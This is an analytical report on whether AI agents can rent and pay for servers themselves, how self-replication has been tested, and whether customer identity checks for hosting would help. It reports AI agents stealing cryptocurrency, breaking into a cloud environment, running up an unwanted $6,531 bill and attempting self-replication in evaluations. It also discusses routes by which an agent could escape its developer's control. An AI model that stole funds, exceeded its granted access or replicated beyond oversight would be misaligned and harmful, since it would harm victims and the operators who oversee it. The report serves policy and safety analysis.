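To rent a server, an agent has to hold money, find a seller, get through sign-up, pay, install its software and keep paying. If a person lends the agent a bank card, the cardholder is still the customer and can cancel the card. The agent can create its own cryptocurrency wallet in seconds, but a new wallet is empty, so the agent has to receive, earn or steal its first funds. *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* (Tom's Hardware) describes a test in which an agent stole cryptocurrency to pay a transaction fee.

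An agent can easily find a seller, since hosts publish their prices and many accept orders directly from programs. Sign-up requirements range from nothing to photos of the customer's face. According to the summary of *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, a podcast interview with the Alby developer Roland Bewick, agents need hosts without identity checks because they can't solve captchas, upload an ID or wait for a confirmation email. This is partly an exaggeration, since an agent with a mailbox can read an email. But an agent has no identity document of its own, so if a host requires one, a person has to supply it or the agent has to deceive the host.

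Installing software on a rented machine is ordinary work for agents that write and run code. Renewing the lease is no harder, but the agent has to do it every month, and it may lose the server the first time it can't pay.

### How an agent pays with x402

Web servers answer requests with numbered codes, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402 means "payment required". Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) explains that the web's early designers included it before any suitable digital currency existed. The x402 protocol uses this code to let a program receive a bill, pay it and get what it requested without opening a payment page.

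*Agent Cloud*, io.net's guide to renting its GPUs through an agent, describes the exchange in detail. If an agent asks for a machine that costs $10 but has only $6.30 in its account, io.net sends back a bill instead of the machine. The bill covers the $3.70 shortfall and the payment provider's fee, and might come to $3.82. It lists the amount in millionths of a dollar (3820000), the token, the blockchain and the receiving address. The token is currently USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on the Solana blockchain.

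The agent sends exactly that amount in one transfer and then repeats its original request. The account now has enough credit, so io.net starts the machine. If the agent sends too little, io.net holds the money and adds no credit until the rest arrives. The agent also has to use the address on each new bill, not an old one. The minimum payment is $1, and any surplus stays in the account.

This version of x402 still requires an account. In the protocol's more general form, the agent signs a payment with its wallet key and attaches the signature when it repeats its request. The seller can check that the signature is valid without knowing who made it. If the same key later signs a request to restart or extend the server, the seller knows that the request comes from whoever paid. One key can therefore replace both the usual password and the card on file.

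Lightning Labs promotes a similar protocol, L402, for bitcoin payments over the Lightning network. An agent that pays a Lightning invoice receives a secret number, which it can show to the seller as a receipt.

A key can't do everything an account does. The seller has nobody to contact about a complaint and can't pursue an unpaid bill, so it will normally want payment in advance. If the agent loses the key, it can't ask for a new password, and anyone who copies the key can take both the money and the server.

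### Alby's agent and its child

Alby makes wallet software for the Lightning network. Bewick worked with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model run commands and use online services. According to the interview summary, his agent rented a server, bought AI credits and funded a second, "child" agent, all with Lightning payments. It rented the server from LNVPS, which doesn't check identities, and bought the credits from PayPerQ, which sells access to AI models without requiring an account.

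Bewick designed the project, so the agent did not decide for itself that it needed a server or a child. He presumably supplied the bitcoin too, since nobody has reported that the agent earned any. In Alby's published instructions for other users, a person starts the wallet software, creates a connection to it and gives that connection to the agent. A connection can have a monthly budget, for example 50,000 satoshis (0.0005 bitcoin). But another of Alby's tools lets an agent manage the wallet software itself, including creating new connections and setting their budgets, so a budget does little to restrict an agent that has this tool.

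The PayPerQ credits paid for models running on other companies' machines. The rented server therefore held the agent's program, files and access to money, but no model weights. It is unclear which model made the purchases.

Alby (2026) called this the first autonomous AI purchase recorded at PayPerQ and LNVPS. The public accounts come from Alby and from interviews with Bewick, and no outsider appears to have checked the payments or the agent's logs. The story is still easy to believe, because both sellers deliberately serve customers who don't identify themselves. The same agent may not be able to buy from an ordinary host.

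Bewick also wants to keep an agent's activity from being tied to its owner's name. That protects the owner's privacy but would also make the owner harder to find if the agent attacked somebody.

### Conway's Automaton

Automaton, an open-source agent from a project called Conway, is meant to pay for its own servers. On GitHub, its creator, Sigil Wen, defines an automaton as a self-improving, self-replicating agent that runs continuously with no human operator and stops existing if it cannot pay.

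In February 2026, Wen claimed that thousands of these agents were already running and trying to earn money on prediction markets and by selling software, according to *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview. The agents were also reportedly using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. That amount would rent MaxiDed's typical VPS for abuse for more than two years, so most of it must have paid for something other than keeping one small server online. It is unclear whether one agent or many spent the credit, and the figure doesn't show how much the agents earned.

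People presumably start these agents and put the first money into their wallets. Wen also buys the physical servers behind Conway Cloud, where the agents rent their machines. An agent that pays rent there is a customer of its own creator, who could presumably switch it off. This doesn't show that the agent could rent from an unrelated host.

Wen expects agents to outnumber people eventually as the cost of running AI models falls. It is less clear which models existing agents use or where those models run. All the figures come from Wen, and nobody appears to have published accounts showing that an automaton covered its own costs for any length of time.

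### io.net's Agent Cloud

io.net's Agent Cloud is a commercial product. The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), a press release from the launch on 25 March, said agents could obtain GPUs "without human intervention". BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026) said they could also do so without an identity form or login.

io.net's own guide contradicts the claim about logins. A person has to get an API key, a secret code that identifies their account, from io.net's website and put it in the agent's settings. The agent can then look for hardware, compare prices, and rent, extend or cancel machines. If the credit runs out, it can top up the account through x402, provided it has a wallet with USDC in it.

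The user also sets the goal. In one of the guide's examples, the user asks the agent to find the cheapest cluster of four H100s and run the user's program on it. The guide lists Claude Code and Cursor among the suitable agents, and these normally rely on models running on AI companies' servers. The rented GPUs run the user's job, which need not include the agent itself.

The guide is good evidence that the tools exist, since io.net's customers would notice if they didn't, but it doesn't show that any agent has used them to support itself. The company can also close the agent's account.

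### A server without a model

Alby's child agent could run on an ordinary VPS because its program is small. The program sends a description of the situation to a model on a company's machines, receives an instruction and carries it out. If the company's model stops responding, the program stays on the server but can do very little until it connects to another model.

An agent that runs its own weights doesn't depend on such a company, but it needs GPUs, and the GPUs for a large model cost hundreds of times as much as a small VPS. If the agent's developer keeps the weights secret, the agent would also first have to copy them from the developer's computers. An agent that has rented a VPS is therefore still a long way from escaping its developer's control.

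### What controlled tests have measured

RepliBench (2025), a set of tasks from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests AI models on the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. The tasks include simplified versions of buying computing from a cloud provider and passing an identity check for a financial service.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tasks, which cover obtaining model weights and computing power, copying a model onto a machine and keeping it there. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, so paying for a server was one of the easier steps. They struggled more with installing a copy and keeping access to the machine.

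A model with a 60% success rate on separate tasks would do much worse if it had to complete them one after another. With a 60% chance at each of six steps and no retries, it would complete all six only about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). With a 95% chance at each step, it would succeed about 74% of the time. Real agents can often retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but a moderate improvement on single steps could greatly increase the chance of completing the whole sequence.

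The 2025 results are also old by now. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would have grown sixteenfold in the 16 months after July 2025. Current models would probably score much higher on RepliBench, but that wouldn't show whether a real host would accept the order or notice something odd about the customer.

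Two tests from 2026 did not require agents to rent a server, so no seller could refuse them and they had no lease to renew. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, researchers gave agents machines and asked them to keep a service running as demand changed. In a newer version, an automated process kept shutting down parts of the agents' deployment, and the researchers checked whether the agents would copy themselves in response. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested models that copied themselves onto other computers by breaking into them.

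*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It counts the RepliBench paper as weak evidence against the ability to replicate autonomously and a study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence for it. No agent in either study kept replicating without help while it acquired resources, avoided detection and expanded. But both studies date from 2025, so the review can't establish what the models of late 2026 can do.

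A model that can do this would not necessarily try. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) says leading agents have attempted it in controlled evaluations. Both can be true if the evaluations gave the agents a reason to replicate.

### Has renting stopped being a serious obstacle?

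The best argument that an AI agent has rented a server by itself is that EternalSeedBox, file-sharing software with no AI model, can do it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* describes how the software works. A person sets up the first server by hand. After that, each server follows fixed rules and checks its funds every twelve hours. When it can afford a copy, it orders a VPS from SporeStack, a marketplace that sells to programs for bitcoin. It then logs in, installs the software, creates a wallet for the copy and sends it some money.

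The real SporeStack might cause problems that the tests on a replica missed. Still, if a few fixed rules are enough to rent a server from a host like this, an AI agent is unlikely to fail for lack of ability. EternalSeedBox can buy only from SporeStack, so its fleet would stop growing if SporeStack closed or changed its ordering system. An AI agent might cope better with such a change by reading the error message and trying another host.

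Somebody still has to pay the rent, which is €3.27 a day for each EternalSeedBox server. In one test, the researchers gave the first server €10,000 and no further income. It grew to a fleet of 33 within 25 simulated days, and the last server expired on day 153. The same money would have kept a single server running for more than eight years. Copying protects the fleet against the loss of one machine, but it uses up a fixed sum much sooner.

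The program's rule for copying explains why growth stopped so early. Suppose a server has enough money for R days, including 30 that it has already paid for. It pays for the copy's first 30 days, then gives the copy 40% of the bitcoin it has left. The parent is left with

R − 30 − 0.4 × (R − 60) = 0.6R − 6 days

By default, a server must keep enough money to run for at least 90 days, so it can copy itself only if R, the number of days its money will last, is 160 or more. A server with enough money for 200 days would keep enough for 114, and its copy would start with enough for 86. Neither could make another copy without new income.

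In a second test, the servers received income, and the fleet survived for 510 days, until the host computer crashed. But the researchers had set the payments at up to ten times the rent, because their test network lost about half of all transfers. Even so, 190 servers expired, partly because the researchers paused the payments whenever the fleet reached 60 servers. The researchers did not settle who would pay for the service in real life.

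*Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions trading stocks and cryptocurrencies as one way an AI agent might earn money. An agent could also sell its work, but it would have to compete with people who use the same models and don't need to hide. Income is a modest obstacle for an agent that uses somebody else's model, because it would have to earn only a few euros a day for a small VPS, plus the cost of using the model. It is a much larger obstacle for an agent that runs a large model itself, because the eight H100s it needs would cost more than $520 a day.

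Earning money also makes an agent easier to detect. Its customers have to be able to find it, and most blockchains show its payments publicly. The host can see how much data the server sends, and if the agent uses a company's model, that company can see its requests. Any of them might notice an agent that attacks other computers, but they have much less reason to look at one that quietly does paid work and pays its rent.

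A model company that did notice could cut the agent off, but this may not work for long. *Self-Sovereign Agent* names intermediaries, such as OpenRouter, that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency. If an agent buys through one, the model company may see only the intermediary's account, just as a cloud company may see only a reseller. An agent might also find a model it doesn't have to pay for. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that criminals built to take over AI models left open on the internet, steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

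No company can withdraw a model that the agent has downloaded and runs itself. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in late 2025 that downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so they will probably soon match what the leading models can do now in such tests. The agent would then have to pay for GPUs, so it would still need income.

Keeping the software repaired and updated is another difficulty. Every minute, each EternalSeedBox server checks one online code repository and installs any new version it finds, without verifying who wrote it. Whoever controls the repository can therefore change or stop the entire fleet, which undermines the system's independence. The researchers plan to replace this arrangement with a vote. An AI agent could perhaps repair its own software, but a bad repair might cut it off from its server or its wallet, with no operator to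 fix the problem.

An agent with money can probably rent a VPS from a willing seller today, and these replies don't show otherwise. They do suggest that it would struggle to keep operating for months without a person's help, especially if it had to run its own model.

### An agent that rented too much

The known cases of agents obtaining computers against somebody's wishes mostly involve theft, which doesn't require a wallet, a seller or a lease. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI agent broke into an isolated computing environment on the cloud platform Modal and used it to launch the wider attack, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026).

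The nearest known case of unwanted renting happened in May 2026 on DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet connections. InfoQ (2026) reports that the operator of an AI agent gave it full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning the network. Most machines on DN42 are small VPSs, but the agent rented far more computing power than the job needed. Lan Tian, a network engineer who came across the agent, wrote in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. That is about $270 an hour if the agent ran up the whole bill in that time. According to InfoQ, cloud companies' billing alerts arrive about a day after the spending, so a warning would have come too late to prevent most of it.

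The operator then asked DN42's members for donations and argued that the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. Other DN42 users had toyed with the agent and may have added to the cost by making it send useless traffic. Some readers on Hacker News wondered whether the episode was staged. Lan Tian's account is detailed, but AWS has not publicly confirmed the bill.

Even if every detail is true, the agent did not escape anyone's control. The operator had supplied the goal, the account and permission to spend, and objected only to the amount. The agent never had to find its own money or get past a sign-up page. The operator could end the rentals because AWS knew whose account it was. If the agent had paid for a VPS from its own wallet, as Alby's agent did, the operator would have needed the agent's keys or the host's help to shut the server down.

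## Would compulsory identity checks close the gap?

A law could make every hosting company learn as much about its customers as AWS knew about the operator of the DN42 agent. India has such a law, but as of December 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union does. Compulsory checks would give police more names when criminals rent from companies that obey the law, but would do little about hosts abroad that don't. They would also make lawful privacy services keep records that could endanger their users. The case for checks is stronger for the largest AI training runs, where a check costs almost nothing compared with the rent.

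### The American proposal

In Executive Order 13984 (2021), signed the day before his first term ended, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign customers of American cloud companies. Trump complained that foreign hackers moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence before officials could get information about the old ones. He also blamed foreign resellers for making it easier to rent American servers unnoticed.

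The order covers almost any rented computer on which customers can run their own software, including free trials, virtual private servers and whole physical machines. For each foreign customer, the provider would have to record a name, an address, a national identification number, contact details and the source of payment, such as a cryptocurrency wallet. It would also have to record the time and IP address of each login. These login records could be as useful as the name, because a customer who gives a false name still has to connect from some IP address.

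Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule, but it didn't publish one until January 2024, about two and a half years late. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) explains that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would each need a "customer identification program" to collect and check customers' identity information. The legal publisher JD Supra adds that they would not have to verify American customers unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold the service to a foreigner. But a host can't tell whether a new customer is American without asking, so it would probably have to ask everybody for some identifying information.

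If the customer was a company, the host would also have to identify the people behind it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes them as those who have substantial control of the company or own at least 25% of it. The proposal also covered content delivery networks and proxy services, which can hide where a server is.

The department does not appear to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, records it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. By then Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had extended the plan to foreign customers who train large AI models. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions that revocation but still lists Trump's 2021 order among the steps taken against foreign cyberattacks. The department could therefore still issue the general identity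 rule, but the part about AI training has lost its original basis.

### Resellers and machine owners

Under the 2024 proposal, an American cloud company could sell to foreign resellers only if they ran their own identification programme. BitLaunch, for example, would have had to start checking the customers who used its American cloud servers or stop selling those servers. It could presumably have kept renting out its own servers in Europe as before.

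Trump's order does not mention markets run by software, but it defines a provider as any American person or company, or anyone located in the United States, who offers this kind of computing. That seems to include an American who rents out an H100 on Akash, and even a householder who rents out a gaming card through Homenode. These owners would then have to identify foreign renters who appear only as wallet addresses. They could argue that a lease on a blockchain is not the "formal business relationship" that the order's definition of an account requires, although the blockchain does record the transaction. The department could also exempt small suppliers.

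A foreign owner with a machine outside the United States would have no duty to check a renter's identity, and the renter could accept that owner's bid. Wu points out that nobody has settled who is accountable when an anonymous developer runs an AI agent on a decentralised network.

### The 2026 rule on AI chips

For a long time, American export rules restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China but not their rental. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud is not an export. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites reports that China may be renting computing power equal to 670,000 H100s, which would increase its total supply of advanced AI computing by about 60%.

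The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will supply a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any indirect owners.

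The rule measures computing in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, the duty begins above a total of 12 million. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold works out at

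12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Eight H100s come to about 1% of that threshold. Akash's 249 GPUs in June 2026 would have reached only a third of it even if all had been H100s. A cluster just under the threshold could still finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days, on the same assumptions as the earlier training calculation.

Morrison Foerster adds that chips at several sites count together if the sites are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. This makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster across buildings. It is unclear whether "linked" could also cover a market where independent owners rent out unconnected machines.

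Although the rule does not forbid anonymous rentals, it comes close to a compulsory identity check above 760 H100s, because a data centre can hardly rule out a Chinese parent company without finding out who the customer is. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it was for CyberBunker's staff, because American export regulations treat deliberately avoiding facts as evidence of knowledge.

Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The act would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, whereas the November rule works through exports and transfers of the chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the Senate had not voted on the act by the end of July, and that the act leaves the choice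 of chips, countries and licences to later regulations. The Senate's version applies to governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. IAPS warns that it covers only rented infrastructure, so a customer could train the same model on a service where the cloud company manages the machines.

A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June 2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) says it would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Neither bill by itself would require a host to identify the customer of a $10 VPS.

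### Europe and India

EU law requires some related businesses to check their customers' identities, but it has no general rule requiring hosting companies to check who rents their servers. Under the Digital Services Act, online marketplaces must collect and check the details of traders who sell to consumers. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires domain registries and registrars to collect and verify a domain holder's name, email address and phone number. Neither duty covers a person who rents a VPS and uses only its IP address.

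The EU's e-evidence regulation, due to apply from 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a hosting provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Both a reseller and the company it buys from can receive such an order. But the regulation does not require either to collect customers' names, so a KYC-free cloud may have little to hand over. On a permissionless market, investigators would have to send the order to the machine's owner or to a company such as the operator of Akash's website.

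India goes much further. In April 2022 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies, VPS sellers and VPN services to record each customer's verified name, address and phone number. They must also record the dates and purpose of the rental, the IP addresses the customer received, the email and IP address used at sign-up, and who owns the customer if it is a company. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The wording covers VPS resellers, but the order was clearly not written for people who rent out machines through a blockchain.

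The most visible early effect was that lawful companies withdrew their servers from India. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN all did so in 2022, and ExpressVPN and Surfshark kept offering Indian IP addresses from servers in other countries. There appears to be no published measurement of whether crime from Indian servers fell.

### Three purchases, from a VPS to a cluster

Some proposals would check every customer, as India does, and others would check only the few who rent enormous amounts of computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the best-known proposal of the second kind. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to set a threshold high enough to spare ordinary developers and to adjust it over time. Cloud companies would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report any customers who were high-risk.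 Egan and Heim argued that controlling rentals is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners issued in November 2025 relies on voluntary vetting and is aimed at a different kind of customer. It is meant to make it harder for bulletproof hosts to lease equipment and connections from internet providers. A provider that followed it would closely vet a reseller who wanted hundreds of servers, but would vet the people who later rented one only indirectly.

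The table shows how these proposals would apply to a $10 VPS, the eight-chip machine that costs about $15,700 a month on Akash, and the 32,000 H100s needed to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

| Proposal | $10 VPS | Eight H100s | 32,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every customer | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Check foreign customers (US proposal of 2024) | Checked if foreign | Checked if foreign | Checked if foreign |
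| Check above a computing threshold | Not checked | Not checked | Checked |
| Voluntary vetting | Up to the host | Up to the host or machine owner | Very likely checked |

An identity check could take a noticeable share of the host's income from the VPS. If the check costs $2 and the customer stays for three months, the host would spend almost 7% of the $30 it receives. It would also spend staff time on rejected documents and lose the customers who give up. In return, police would have a name to start from if the server hosted a fake bank page, and the host could refuse the same person's next order. An AI agent with its own wallet could no longer rent from that host unless somebody lent it an identity.

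Eight H100s can run a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, and a $2 identity check would add little to the cost of renting them. But every threshold designed for the largest training runs excludes them. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many university groups and small companies, and on Akash the duty to check would probably fall on whoever owned the machine.

The 32,000 chips have about 42 times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule starts to apply. A seller would be very unlikely to rent out about $190 million worth of computing without a contract and some idea of who was paying, so a compulsory check would rarely reveal an unknown customer. It would mainly give the government a reliable record of who was training what, and a way to stop the training.

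A badly drawn threshold could miss even this run. Biden's revoked order had a provisional test with two main conditions, more than 10²⁶ operations and a single cluster able to perform 10²⁰ a second. Meeting the second takes about 100,000 H100s, so a 90-day run on 32,000 of them would not have qualified. Thresholds also go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, which is why Egan and Heim wanted the government to be able to change the threshold they proposed.

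### False names and shell companies

Criminals already get past many of the voluntary identity checks that hosts run, sometimes with stolen or forged passports. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the aim of the American proposal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that deficiencies in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

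An identity check can be worthwhile even if some criminals pass it. A forged document costs money, and reusing one may link accounts that otherwise looked unrelated. The login records in Trump's order would also help link accounts. But a borrowed identity leads the police to the wrong person first, and someone whose passport a criminal has copied may have to explain a server they never rented.

CISA and its partners advise providers to make new customers send a verification code instead of receiving one, because bulletproof hosts often use email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. Few hosts seem to use this check. The agencies also suggest asking companies for a Legal Entity Identifier, an international registration number. The guidance gives no figures on how many bad customers either check would stop.

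Company checks would have worked in only some of the known cases. Checking Germany's public register would have exposed the person who used metaspinner's name, but a register check would not have exposed WorkTitans, the genuine Dutch company that took over Stark's IP addresses. The proposed American rule would have required the names of the people who controlled such a company. Those names are more useful than a company number, but the host would still have to notice that a recruitment firm had no obvious need for a large block of IP addresses.

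### Sellers outside the rule

A national rule binds the sellers that the country can reach, and small servers are on sale almost everywhere. If only American hosts had demanded passports, MaxiDed's merchants could have turned to their suppliers in Moldova, Russia or the Netherlands. Lawful businesses can move their machines quickly, as India's VPN companies did, and a criminal with one VPS has far less to move.

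Governments that want identity checks could argue that the checks don't need to cover the whole world. If most large, well-connected hosts asked for identification, criminals would crowd into the rest, and defenders could treat traffic from those networks with more suspicion. This might work, but it would harm honest customers who chose the same hosts for privacy or price. It would also push some criminals toward bulletproof hosts, the opposite of what CISA and its partners want.

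The United States has more power over AI chips than over ordinary servers. The November 2026 rule still applies to the chips after export and, according to Morrison Foerster, even when they are built into a foreign-made product. A data centre in Malaysia can ignore an American rule about VPS customers more easily than one that could cut off its supply of Nvidia chips. No comparable restriction applies to the cheap processors that are enough to host a phishing page.

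Identity checks would burden small hosts more than large ones because small hosts have fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of software and staff. Trump's order told the department to avoid an undue burden and allowed it to exempt companies that followed good security practices. The law firm Miller & Chevalier notes that the 2024 proposal would have given providers up to a year to prepare and let small resellers adopt the programme of the cloud company above them. Resellers that did so would not have to design their own checks, but the larger company would gain more influence over whom they could serve.

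### The risk to privacy services

A host that verifies its customers has to store the results, and those records can leak. Media Land's customer database became public in 2025. An honest host could have the same kind of breach, and its records would include passports and login histories. The host can reduce the risk by having a specialist company examine the documents and storing only confirmation that each customer passed, but the specialist then becomes the target. Trump's order requires secure storage and limits on third-party access, but it can't guarantee either, and it doesn't keep the records from the government.

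The government may be the main danger to a dissident or a journalist. The Italian collective Autistici/Inventati, founded in 2001, provided email, websites and mailing lists to activists, journalists and civil society groups. On 26 August 2026 the US Treasury designated it a global terrorist organisation, alleging that its encrypted email, web hosting and other services supported violent antifascist groups. CircleID reports that the American registry that runs the .org domain suspended the collective's domain name, and that financial companies restricted its accounts. Eleven days after the designation, the collective announced that it was closing, which affected about 16,000 email accounts, 10,000 blogs, 5,500 mailing lists and 1,500 websites.

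On 13 October, Dutch police removed one of its servers from a data centre in Amsterdam under a formal US request for legal assistance. They were copying the contents for the American authorities and expected to return the machine afterwards. The police have not said what information they will pass on. CircleID's account, which draws on Dutch newspapers, does not give the evidence for the allegation.

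The collective was reportedly designated for supporting violent groups, not for lacking identity checks, so checking its users would not necessarily have protected it. Checks could have made the seizure far more damaging to those users. If the server had held a verified name for every mailbox, the copy would have given American investigators thousands of names, most of them probably of people nobody suspected of violence. Investigators can also identify users from mail and login records, but a register of passports would make this much quicker and leave little doubt.

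The US government could reply that investigators need such records precisely when a service has violent users. A judge could order a host to reveal only one customer. But copying a whole server exposes everyone on it, and users can't know in advance which government will ask for their data or whom it will call a terrorist. The US sanctions also closed this collective within two weeks, whereas Aeza and Stark carried on under new company names. A lawful service with a well-known domain and ordinary bank accounts is much easier to shut down than a host that has prepared for a shutdown.

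Checking identity only above a high computing threshold would avoid most of this harm, because a mailing list needs far less computing power than 760 H100s provide. A universal check could exempt journalists or charities, but someone would have to decide who qualified, and applicants would have to identify themselves to be considered.

### Controls that don't need the customer's name

Other measures act on the server or the host and leave the customer anonymous. A government could require upstream providers to disconnect a host that repeatedly ignores well-documented complaints. The best evidence that this could work is the temporary fall in spam after McColo's disconnection, which didn't require anyone to learn a customer's name. Stark's dependence on MIRhosting suggests that some hosts could still be cut off this way. Disconnection also affects honest customers, so the rule would need to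 require clear evidence, a warning and a chance to appeal.

Address registries could check hosts' identities more carefully before giving them new numbers, which would affect far fewer parties than checking every cloud customer. Registries hand out thousands of autonomous system numbers a year, while a single group of fraudsters opened 130,000 cloud accounts. A registry that compared each application with the public company register would have had a good chance of stopping the false metaspinner network. Registries could also require every leased block to show a working address for complaints, which many now seem to lack. Nobody has measured how much crime such rules would prevent, and they would barely affect hosts that rent servers inside other companies' networks.

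Faster responses to complaints would help against those hosts. The Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies in the EU to provide an easy way to report illegal content and to tell affected customers why they removed something. BitLaunch goes further and usually shuts down reported servers before investigating. By its own count, the share of its addresses used as command-and-control servers has more than halved since 2021. Other changes may have contributed, but the drop suggests that a host can reduce abuse without checking customers' identities.

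Acting quickly on complaints can stop fraud, but it can just as easily silence a critic if the complaint is false. An anonymous journalist may be unable to object without revealing who they are. A host could let customers respond through their accounts before it deletes anything, and shut sites down immediately only in cases such as live phishing pages, where an outsider can confirm the harm in a few minutes.

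A cloud company charges for large AI workloads by the GPU-hour, so it knows how many chips an account is using and for how long. A training run typically keeps many chips busy for weeks, and the company can see this pattern without reading the customer's data. It could let small customers stay anonymous and ask for identification only when an account approached the threshold.

Such monitoring would work less well if a customer split the work among several accounts or companies, since the provider could not easily tell that they belonged together. Slow links between separate sites would hamper training split this way, but would matter much less for running many copies of a finished model. On Akash, no central company watches the total, although anyone can add up the public leases of a single wallet. Eight H100s running a downloaded model would look much like an ordinary chatbot business in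 any of these systems. No published trials show how often such monitoring would miss a large run or flag an innocent one.

Spending limits are a simpler control and could catch mistakes as well as misuse. A $500 limit would have stopped the DN42 agent in about two hours, provided AWS measured spending as it happened.
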